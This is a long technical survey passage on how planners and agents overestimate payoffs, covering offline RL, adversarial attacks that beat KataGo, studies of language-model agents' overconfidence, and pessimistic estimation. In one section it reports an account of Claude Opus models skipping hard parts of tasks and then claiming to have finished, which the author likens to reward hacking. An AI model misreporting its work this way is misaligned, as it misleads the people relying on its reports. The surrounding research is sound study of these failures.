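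### Plans that assume luck

Some systems, such as Decision Transformer, choose actions without searching through plans. Engineers train a policy on recorded data to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total return the agent went on to earn. They then give the policy a high return as input, and it takes the actions that usually came before such a return in the data.

Suppose the data contain a safe action that always pays 10 points and a gamble that pays 100 points once in 100 tries and nothing otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a return is proportional to

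P(return | action) × P(action).

The safe action never pays 100, so its probability given a return of 100 is zero. A policy asked for 100 will therefore always gamble, and it will earn 1 point on average. This holds even if the data contain 1,000 safe actions for every gamble, and more data won't change it. If the engineers asked for 10 points instead, the policy would choose the safe action and earn 10.

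The policy is asked for 100 points but does not predict how many it will get. There is an overestimate only if someone assumes 100 is reachable, in which case it is 99 points. The regret is 9 points.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses this problem using an example with three equally common actions. One always earns 1 point, while another sometimes earns 1 point but loses 2.5 on average. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the losing action a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17.

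They also prove that, with unlimited data, the policy achieves the requested target every time only if selecting the episodes that reached the target doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because it succeeds once in 100 tries overall but every time in the episodes that returned 100.

To fix this, they replace each episode's return with the average for similar behaviour. A neural network sorts episodes into groups that reveal the agent's choices but not its luck, and each episode gets its group's average return. In the example above, every gamble would get a label of 1 and every safe action a label of 10, so an engineer who asks for the highest available label would get the safe action.

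They compared this method, ESPER, with Decision Transformer and Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning on three tasks that involve chance. The highest possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The researchers created these tasks for the study and used only three random seeds. They argue that most standard tests hid the problem because little or nothing in them depends on chance, so a sequence of actions that worked once usually works again.

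### Targets that cannot be reached

When a planner aims for a target state it has generated itself, the plan's real value is the reward collected on the way plus the discounted value of the state the agent ends up in. If the target is unreachable, a planner that doesn't check for this will count the target's value instead. For example, if the target is worth 90 points and the agent ends up in a state worth 20, the estimate is 70 points too high, ignoring discounting.

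*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* illustrates two kinds of unreachable target with a game in which an agent crosses a field of lava, collects a sword and a shield, and fights a monster. Some targets don't correspond to any state of the game, such as a picture of the field with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. For instance, the agent can't drop the sword, so after picking it up, it can't return to any state where it doesn't have the sword. The second kind is easy to overlook because these states look normal and the agent may have visited them before.

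A planner that uses false targets to choose its next action may follow an impossible plan. If it trains a value function on imagined experience that includes these targets, the false values can spread to real states through bootstrapping.

The paper's evaluator predicts how many steps the agent will need to reach each target, and uses this prediction to reject targets that seem infeasible. The number of steps is 0 once the agent arrives, infinite if the episode ends first, and otherwise one more than the number needed from the next state. The evaluator learns the probability of each number of steps, so it can estimate the chance of reaching a target within any time limit up to a fixed maximum.

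Hindsight relabelling, a common way to create training examples, takes a state the agent happened to reach and treats it as if it had been the target. This is an efficient way to learn about reachable targets, but it provides no examples of impossible ones. The researchers therefore add targets produced by the planner's own generator and states from other episodes of the same task. They report fewer impossible plans and better performance for several types of agent. The evaluator can also wrongly reject a reachable target, and the planner may then choose a riskier one.

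### False values where the plan ends

Even if every predicted state is reachable, the value V(s_H) at the end of the plan may be wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how serious this error can be. It tested methods that learn a world model from a fixed dataset and then train a policy on short imagined runs inside it, subtracting a penalty wherever the model seems uncertain. When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, all of these methods failed completely in most environments.

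This happens because of where the imagined runs stop. Suppose each run starts from a state in the dataset and lasts five steps. A state that takes at least five steps to reach from any state in the dataset can appear only at the end of a run. The agent uses its estimate of that state's value to update earlier states, but no run continues from it, so the agent never learns whether the estimate is right. If the estimate is 500 and the true value is 50, then with γ = 0.99 it adds about 475 to the value of the state where the run began, instead of about 48. The policy then learns to head for the overvalued state.

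This resembles extrapolation error for actions missing from a dataset, except that the unchecked values are for states at the edge of what the runs can reach. Using the true dynamics removes the uncertainty, and therefore the penalty, but the false values remain. This suggests that the penalties had helped partly by accident, by keeping the policy away from poorly covered states. Longer runs would correct more of these values, but with a learned model they would also accumulate prediction errors.

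Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured the combined effect of errors in a planner's model and in its final value. In the tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. Two of the planners sampled many plans and refined the best ones. Another repeatedly improved a single plan by calculating how a small change to each action would affect the plan's predicted return. One might expect this gradient-based planner to exploit the model's errors more, since it moves directly towards plans whose returns the model overestimates.

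For each plan, Younger subtracted the discounted return the robot actually received from the return the planner had predicted. Every planner overestimated, by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30 steps. Reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1, so these gaps are all larger than two goal bonuses. The gap grew with the length of the plan, but each length used a separately trained model, so the longer plans may not be the cause.

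When the gradient-based planner started from a sampled plan, it overestimated by about as much as the sampling planners did. When it started from its own previous plan, it had the smallest overestimate at 10 steps but the largest at 20 and 30. Younger found no evidence that adding gradient-based search to sampling increased exploitation.

The similar gaps suggest a common cause. Younger attributes the optimism to the final value, which the system learned with an upper expectile that gives extra weight to high values, but the study didn't test this by changing the expectile. If the excess is about the same for every plan, it makes the forecast too high but has little effect on which plan the system chooses.

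These gaps may also be too small. Younger measured them only where at least 299 steps remained in the episode, to leave enough time for later rewards. An episode ends when the robot enters a hazard, and under most of the safety settings, about two thirds of these accidents happened in the first 300 steps. The measurement therefore leaves out many of the plans that went worst.

The planners overestimated safety much less than return. A separate part of the model predicted the distance to the nearest hazard. When a plan satisfied the safety rule in the model, the robot rarely entered a hazard within the length of the plan. For most planners, it did so about once in 2,000 steps, compared with about once in 30 steps after a plan that broke the rule. A model can thus predict return unreliably but still give useful warnings of danger.

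Planners can also lower the final value when it seems uncertain. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) trains several value functions and subtracts a penalty of up to half the standard deviation of their estimates. The study combined this penalty with two other changes, then removed each of the three in turn. Without the penalty, the average return of a simulated humanoid fell from 387 to 206 on a balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdle task. Returns with the penalty varied widely between training runs (standard deviations of 255 and 200), and the study didn't measure whether the values became more accurate.

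### Go programs and unusual opponents

Errors in the final value can survive even when a Go program knows the rules exactly and searches very far. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, looks ahead from the current position and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. This opponent makes KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The opponent can win even when KataGo's search makes 10 million visits to possible positions before each move.

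One of the researchers learned to use the strategy without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. An opponent can therefore win without calculating further ahead than the program, so the program must be misjudging certain positions. When it turns a winning position into a losing one, it has either overrated the move it chose or underrated the moves that would have won. The result of the game doesn't show which, so these wins are only indirect evidence of overestimation.

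KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from games against such opponents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired program by training a new opponent against it. This opponent forced KataGo into a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games against a version that made 65,536 visits per move. The extra training made the attack harder, since the original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program. More search also helped, but neither method removed the weakness.

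## Do language-model agents overestimate their chance of success?

Language-model agents usually overestimate their chance of success, in some tests by 30 percentage points or more. These agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Researchers can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed and compare its answer with how often it does. The gap varies widely between models, and at least one model from mid-2026 tended to rate its own work too low.

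### From a probability to an expected payoff

Suppose a repair job pays $100 if the agent fixes a program and nothing if it fails, and each attempt uses $50 of computing time. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its expected payoff in dollars is

100p − 50.

Declining the job earns nothing, so the agent should attempt it only if p is above 50%.

If the true chance of success is 35%, an attempt loses $15 on average, so the agent should decline. An agent that puts its chance at 73% expects to gain $23, so it accepts. It has overestimated the reachable reward by $38. In the terms used for the warehouse cart, this is purely an error of reachability, because the agent was right about the prize.

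This overestimate changes the decision only when an attempt costs between $35 and $73. At either probability, the agent should accept if the attempt costs $20 and decline if it costs $80.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

The 35% and 73% in this example are real averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. They come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this copy could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

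| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

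Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gaps between predicted and actual success. It succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but it predicted success almost every time before starting work, and it gave its finished patches a 77% chance of success on average.

The estimates fell as the work went on, and at the three-quarter mark Opus 4.5's average estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate. The drop did little to predict failure, because estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Once the patch was finished, the estimates rose again.

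In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both overestimated each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards their own work can't explain the general pattern. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's on average (74% against 51%), but Gemini rated GPT's higher than its own (91% against 72%).

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can overestimate its chance of success overall and still give higher estimates for easy tasks than for hard ones. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, and discrimination is how well those probabilities separate successes from failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

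Both affect how much the agent earns from the repair jobs. Suppose the agent receives 100 offers and can complete 35 of them. If it accepts them all, it loses $1,500. If it knows only that its average success rate is 35%, it declines them all and breaks even. If it can also tell exactly which 35 it will complete, it accepts only those and earns $1,750.

The three models had little of this second ability. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before they started work, and between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished patches. Every model did slightly worse at review, even though it had more information by then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

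Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would discard the new information.

An instruction that makes a model more pessimistic about every patch will also improve its average forecast, and this seems to be all the instruction did for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the researchers could have achieved the same by lowering all its original estimates. The other two models' estimates fell further on failed patches than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Opus), which suggests that the search found some real faults. These differences could still be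 due to chance, and the bug search cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

### Trends across model families

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested older models on 1,140 short Python problems. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model predicted its chance of solving a problem and then, separately, tried to solve it. The instructions warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake.

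Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones better than chance. More capable Claude models overestimated less and tended to be better at telling the problems apart. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them were still better at telling the problems apart than most Claude models, so the Claude trend started from a low level.

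The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning in this test so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its forecast. They allowed reasoning in another test with longer tasks. Ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The models that reasoned were no better at forecasting than those that didn't.

All the Claude Sonnet models in this test became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Opus 4.5, whose confidence fell. The two studies used different models, tasks and forecasters. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion in the agent's progress.

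### When failure costs money

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. The model also estimated its chance of success with each decision. Every model had previously solved half of the problems and failed the other half.

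A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted which problems it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after receiving its results, eventually accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. However, it hardly got better at picking out the problems it could solve. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%.

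These losses could have come from bad estimates or from a bad rule for acting on them. To find out which, the researchers looked for the threshold probability that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined at each level of accumulated profit. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

If success gains as much as failure loses, a contract is worth accepting when the chance of success is above 50%. The models were risk-averse, meaning their threshold for accepting was higher than 50%. Risk aversion makes a model decline too many contracts, so it can't explain why the models accepted so many they would fail, but their inflated estimates can.

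Barkan and colleagues also show that the decisions are consistent with maximising expected utility, where u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars. At a threshold probability p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

This is weak evidence of rationality, because the models were almost certain to pass this part of the test. The equation produces a utility that rises with wealth for any thresholds between 0 and 1. The consistency of the models' thresholds is more informative.

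An agent may attempt every task even if it estimates its chance of success accurately. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that tests of task completion usually give no credit for holding back, so guessing is at least as good as stopping to ask. If failing and holding back both score zero, even a 1% chance of success justifies an attempt.

An agent can also have reasons to decline a task that don't depend on its chance of success. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes tasks that would be harmful to complete. Attempting one of these tasks is a mistake, but it isn't evidence of overconfidence.

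### Stated probabilities and the estimates behind behaviour

A language model's stated probability may not match whatever estimate guides its actions. The two were closely linked in the contract experiment, but the model had to write its probability immediately before its decision, in the same reply. It may have made a decision that fitted the number, so the link might be weaker if nobody asked for one.

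Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that stated probabilities can leave out useful information. He tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments. Before any special training, its stated confidence predicted success less well than its token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Similarly, in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which compared self-reports from 12 models on 38 tasks, the models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task required predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did.

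A model may also have no special insight into itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were given a record of their past behaviour and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The study was about behaviour in general, but if the same holds for success, an agent's past results may be a better guide to its chance of success than its own estimate.

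Claims about finished work are even harder to interpret. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks, it often skipped difficult parts and then reported that it had finished. Opus 4.6 had the same problem, but less severely. When he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically answered right away that it hadn't.

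An agent that sincerely overestimated its work would probably say yes. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded these models for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to check. If so, the misleading report is closer to reward hacking than to a mistaken forecast. But the admission doesn't show what the model estimated while it was working, because the question may have prompted it to check. Greenblatt also can't tell whether the models believe the excuses they give for stopping early. His account describes one person's unusually demanding use and doesn't measure how often models oversell their work.

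### Newer models and cases of underconfidence

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. The models were GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 9 billion each. The researchers compared the forecasts with the results of up to 32 attempts per task.

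| Model | Success rate, easier test | Overestimate | Success rate, harder test | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On the easier test, the models' average forecasts were all between about 77% and 86%, but their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On the harder test, their forecasts fell by nearly as much as their success rates. They therefore seem to have judged the difficulty of the tests fairly well but their own ability poorly. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

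If forecasts vary less than ability, a model can become better calibrated just by succeeding more often. A high success rate also leaves less room for overestimation. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test that doesn't involve long agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 75% of the time, so it could overestimate its success rate by at most 25 percentage points. Its calibration error was 0.14, measured by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, where the same model succeeded 27% of the time, its calibration error when reviewing its own patches was 0.37.

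This may also explain some cases of underconfidence. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild computer programs and then score their own work from 0 to 100. The true score was the share of hidden tests the new program passed, so the agents were estimating the quality of their work rather than their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

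Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests, compared with 65% for Opus 4.8. Both models often gave themselves scores roughly in the 80s, which is too high for the older model and too low for the newer one. Opus 5 could therefore have become underconfident because its work improved, even if it judged that work no more accurately. It still greatly overrated its work on one especially hard program, where it and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers asked the newer pair of models for their scores differently than the older pair.

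The agents also tended to overestimate how long their work would take. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and needed 17.5. In the main experiments, which used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, most predictions were also too long. An agent that pays for its computing time would then overestimate both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success, and the two errors would partly cancel out. In the repair example, an agent that believed it had a 73% chance of success but expected to pay $80 would correctly decline the job.

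### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara also trained Qwen2.5-7B to make better forecasts. At every step of a task, the model stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. The outcome Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the main part of the training reward for the forecast was

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, this reward averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the forecast c equals p. For example, if the true chance is 20%, the average reward is 0.84 for a forecast of 20% and 0.75 for a forecast of 50%.

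In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The model's success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the success rate because failed attempts lasted longer. A model that always answered 6% would have had almost no calibration error, but it couldn't have told one task from another.

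Discrimination also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara traced this gain mainly to a better ranking of tasks. He found no clear improvement when he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Such training could help an agent decide which tasks to accept, but may not help it notice when an attempt is going wrong. In TextWorld, a different set of text games, training did improve forecasts for attempts at the same task. The improvement was largest at the first step and disappeared when he included the whole attempt.

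## Is believing in too large a payoff costlier than believing in too small a one?

Overestimating a payoff usually does more harm than underestimating one when an agent picks the highest-rated of many options and most of them are poor. With only two options, the two mistakes can be equally harmful. If the errors are mainly in the ratings of good options, underestimating can do more harm.

### Seeking and avoiding

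In 2020, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, gave an informal argument that reward errors are asymmetric. He imagines an engineer who trains an agent with rewards that are occasionally wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward and to avoid whatever earns a low one.
2. A few behaviours earn the wrong reward. It may be too low, as when the agent receives a penalty although nothing bad happened. Or it may be too high, as when the agent receives a large reward for nothing, or escapes a penalty it should have received.
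3. If the reward for a behaviour is too low, the agent avoids that behaviour. This costs little if the agent has other ways to do well.
4. If the reward for a behaviour is too high, the agent seeks that behaviour out. Even a very rare error can then determine most of what the agent does.

Christiano concludes that optimistic errors can be catastrophic, but that pessimistic errors are not a big problem if they are fairly rare and don't affect the only route to a good outcome.

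These are proxy errors, like the reward for crushed parcels in the warehouse. But the argument applies equally to forecasting errors, because it depends only on the agent maximising a score that is sometimes wrong.

Christiano uses the argument to explain why great suffering seems easier to produce than great and lasting joy. Animals benefit from finding easy sources of pleasure, so evolution had to stop them from exploiting sources that didn't help them reproduce. Boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasure may be two of its safeguards. Animals don't look for ways to feel more pain, so pain needed fewer safeguards. He accepts that other explanations are partly right, for example that an injury can harm an animal faster than any event can benefit it.

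Commenters objected that if opportunities for reward and penalty were symmetric, overestimating a payoff should harm a maximising agent as much as underestimating one. One of them reversed the signs in the argument, so that the agent works hard to avoid a wrongly penalised behaviour and misses something good. The reversed argument is weaker, because an agent that avoids one option can still choose any of the others, whereas it gives up all the others when it chooses one.

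### A limit on regret

Buckman and colleagues proved a limit on regret that makes this difference precise. It applies to any agent that picks the highest-scoring option, whether the options are aisles, answers or whole policies.

As in the derivation of the optimizer's curse, let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Let b be the best option and c the one the agent chooses. For any option i,

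μ_b − μ_c = (μ_b − μ_i) + (μ_i − V_i) + (V_i − V_c) + (V_c − μ_c),

because everything on the right except μ_b and μ_c cancels out. The agent chose c for its high estimate, so V_i − V_c is never positive, and dropping it can't make the right side smaller. The last term is the overestimate of the chosen option, which is no greater than the largest overestimate of any option. Therefore

regret ≤ (μ_b − μ_i) + (μ_i − V_i) + max(V_j − μ_j),

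where the maximum is over all options j. This holds for every i, so we can use whichever i gives the lowest limit.

The terms with i involve only one option. Their sum is small if the agent has at least one good option that it doesn't underestimate by much. The maximum involves every option, so a single large overestimate makes it large. To guarantee low regret, an engineer has to prevent a large underestimate of just one good option, but must prevent large overestimates of all the others.

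Suppose the cart can choose among 1,000 routes, and its software underestimates the best route by 3 points and overestimates no route by more than 5. The cart's regret is then at most 8 points. This limit stays the same even if the software underestimates the other 999 routes by 80 points each. If it might instead overestimate one of them by 80, the limit rises to 83.

The limit can rise without regret rising. The limit is always lowest when i is the chosen option c, because c has the largest V_i and so the smallest μ_b − V_i. That limit exceeds the regret by the largest overestimate of any option minus the overestimate of c. Program A in the warehouse chose the aisle it overestimated most, so its limit and its regret were both 20 points. A fourth aisle, worth nothing but estimated at 80 points, would have raised the limit to 50. The program would still have chosen the far aisle, estimated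 at 90, and its regret would still have been 20.

Buckman and colleagues show that the limit can't be lowered in general, using two options worth 0 and 1 that both have an estimate of 1. If the agent picks the worthless option, its regret and the limit are both 1. (The printed proof has the agent pick the better option, which must be a slip, because the regret would then be 0.)

### When the two errors cost the same

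The limit describes the worst case, but the average loss from an error also depends on which options are likely to be misjudged. Suppose one option is worth 10 points, 99 are worth nothing, and the agent's estimates are correct except for one option picked at random. If the error is +12, it affects a worthless option 99 times in 100. The agent then chooses that option over the good one and loses 10 points, so the average loss is 9.9 points. If the error is −12, the agent loses 10 points only when the error affects the good option, so the average loss is 0.1 points.

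| Options worth 10 | Options worth 0 | Average cost of a +12 error | Average cost of a −12 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected loss from a random overestimate is 10 points times the share of worthless options, so it is largest when good options are rare. The underestimate causes no loss once there is a second good option to choose instead. Errors smaller than 10 points cause no loss in any of these cases, because they don't change which option has the highest estimate.

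These figures assume that the error is equally likely to fall on any option. With one good option among 100, overestimates and underestimates would do equal harm if half of all errors fell on the good one. If more than half did, underestimates would do more harm. This could happen if the agent mainly misjudges unfamiliar options and the good option is unfamiliar.

A similar calculation shows that the commenters' objection, that a symmetric world makes the two errors equally harmful, holds when there are two options but not when there are many. Suppose the true values of 100 options are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that good and bad options are equally common. Adding 5 to one random estimate makes the agent choose that option almost every time, which reduces the value it obtains by about 2.5 on average. Subtracting 5 from one random estimate reduces it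 by only about 0.004, because the error matters only if it hits the best option, and the second best is usually almost as good. With two options, the agent loses about 0.56 on average from either error.

Suppose an agent is offered repair jobs one at a time and must accept or decline each. Half the jobs would earn it $15 and the other half would lose it $15. If it overestimates every job by $20, it accepts them all and earns $7.50 less per offer, on average, than an agent that accepts only the good ones. If it underestimates every job by $20, it declines them all and again earns $7.50 less. The one-against-many argument applies to an agent that picks the most promising job from a list of 100, but it gives no reason to prefer an underconfident agent for these accept-or-decline decisions.

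### The pessimism principle

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the danger of overestimation with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. One action succeeds 99% of the time and appears in the data 10,000 times. The other 999 each succeed 1% of the time and appear once. The good action has almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its average reward is slightly below 1. About ten of the bad actions will have succeeded on their only try, which gives them an average of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always choose a bad one, with a regret of 0.98.

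The pessimism principle is to choose the policy with the best value in the worst plausible case. Suppose the agent knows with high probability that each estimate V_i is within u_i of the true value. It can then score each option as

V_i − α × u_i,

where α is a dial from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). This score is at most (1 + α)u_i below the true value and at most (1 − α)u_i above it. Substituting these into the limit on regret gives

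regret ≤ (μ_b − μ_i) + (1 + α)u_i + (1 − α) × max u_j.

If the estimate of the best option is accurate to within 1 point and the least certain estimate to within 30, the limit on regret is 31 points with the dial at 0, 16.5 at 0.5, and 2 at 1, which is full pessimism. Full pessimism can keep the limit low even when the agent lacks good data on the best option. If that option's estimate is uncertain by 30 points, but another option worth 5 points less is uncertain by only 1, the limit is 7.

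Raising α never raises this limit, because u_i can't exceed the largest u_j. But Buckman and colleagues write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. That doesn't follow from the formula, though it may be true of an agent's actual regret, which can be well below the limit.

The penalty has to differ between options, since lowering every estimate equally wouldn't change the choice.

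Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble their example because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data cover few policies well. Their test environment, a grid with 64 squares and four moves, has about 3 × 10^38 policies that always make the same move on a given square. But these policies are all built from the same 256 combinations of square and move. A dataset of 2,000 evenly spread moves would contain each combination about eight times, and so would provide some evidence about every policy.

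In the experiments, agents without pessimism did well when the data came from varied behaviour and poorly when it came from a near-optimal policy. Pessimistic agents usually did well with both. One exception was Freeway, a simplified Atari game, where pessimistic agents barely improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the agent without pessimism came close to optimal play on some of the same datasets.

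### When pessimism has no advantage

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether worst-case guarantees really favour pessimism. They considered an agent that has to choose one option from a fixed set of observations, and scored each option as

average observed reward + c/√n,

where n is the number of observations of that option. A positive c makes the rule optimistic, a negative c makes it pessimistic, and c = 0 makes it neutral.

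They proved that all three kinds of rule can have the same worst-case guarantee. If the true average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c is not too far from zero, the expected regret is at most 12√(L/n_min). Here n_min is the number of observations of the least observed option, and L grows only logarithmically with the number of options and observations. They also proved that no rule can have a much better guarantee. There may be too little data to tell whether the least observed option is the best or the worst. A pessimistic rule may then miss the best option, and an optimistic rule may choose the worst.

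This guarantee is weak when some options have few observations. Regret can't exceed 1 here, so with 1,000 options the formula gives a useful limit only if every option has at least about 1,100 observations. In the example with 1,000 actions, most actions had only one observation, so the result doesn't mean that the three rules would do equally well there.

Nor does it contradict Buckman and colleagues. Their limit on the regret of a pessimistic rule is low when the data cover at least one good option well, while Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes datasets that cover no good option well. Suppose we reverse the example, so that the action with 10,000 tries pays only 10% of the time and the other 999 pay 99% of the time. Nearly all of the 999 will have succeeded on their single try, but one success is such weak evidence that the lower 95% confidence limit on the action's success rate is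 only 5%, compared with about 9.5% for the well-tried action. A pessimistic rule that uses these limits will pick the well-tried action, with a regret of 0.89. Neutral and optimistic rules will pick one of the others, which is almost always the right choice.

Xiao and colleagues also asked which situation is more common. In their calculation, a random subset of the options has unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The optimistic rule can have a smaller limit on regret than the pessimistic rule only if the well-observed options are exactly the worst ones. This happens half the time with two options, one of them well observed, but at most once in 252 cases with ten options, five of them well observed. In simulations that measured the regret itself, the optimistic and pessimistic rules each did better in half the cases with two options, but as the number of options grew, the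 pessimistic rule became the best of the three in nearly all cases.

This comparison assumes that the amount of data doesn't depend on how good an option is. Pessimism has a greater advantage if the data come from people who mostly chose well, as in a record of expert driving. Pessimism does worse if the data come mainly from failures, such as a log of only the routes where the cart had accidents.

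Another of their theorems shows that no rule is nearly the best on every problem. For any rule, there is some problem where another reasonable rule has a regret smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. But both regrets may be too small to matter in practice. The proof uses two options whose true values differ by at least half a point. With 100 observations of each, the difference is a full point, and the neutral rule's regret is less than a trillionth of a point.

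Xiao and colleagues did find a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide the regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if the agent knew which option was best. On this measure, the pessimistic rule is close to the best possible, while neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure penalises a rule less for missing a good option when the data on that option are poor, which is when pessimism tends to miss one. They present the result as a description of pessimism's strengths, not as proof that it is always the right choice.

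### Corrupted rewards

A penalty for uncertainty doesn't help if the agent is confident in a false reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward. Further visits would only confirm the high reading.

They proved that if any reward can be wrong in any way, no policy can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the worst possible regret. The robot can't tell whether its reward for showering or its reward for baking cakes is false. Doing better therefore requires some assumption about the errors.

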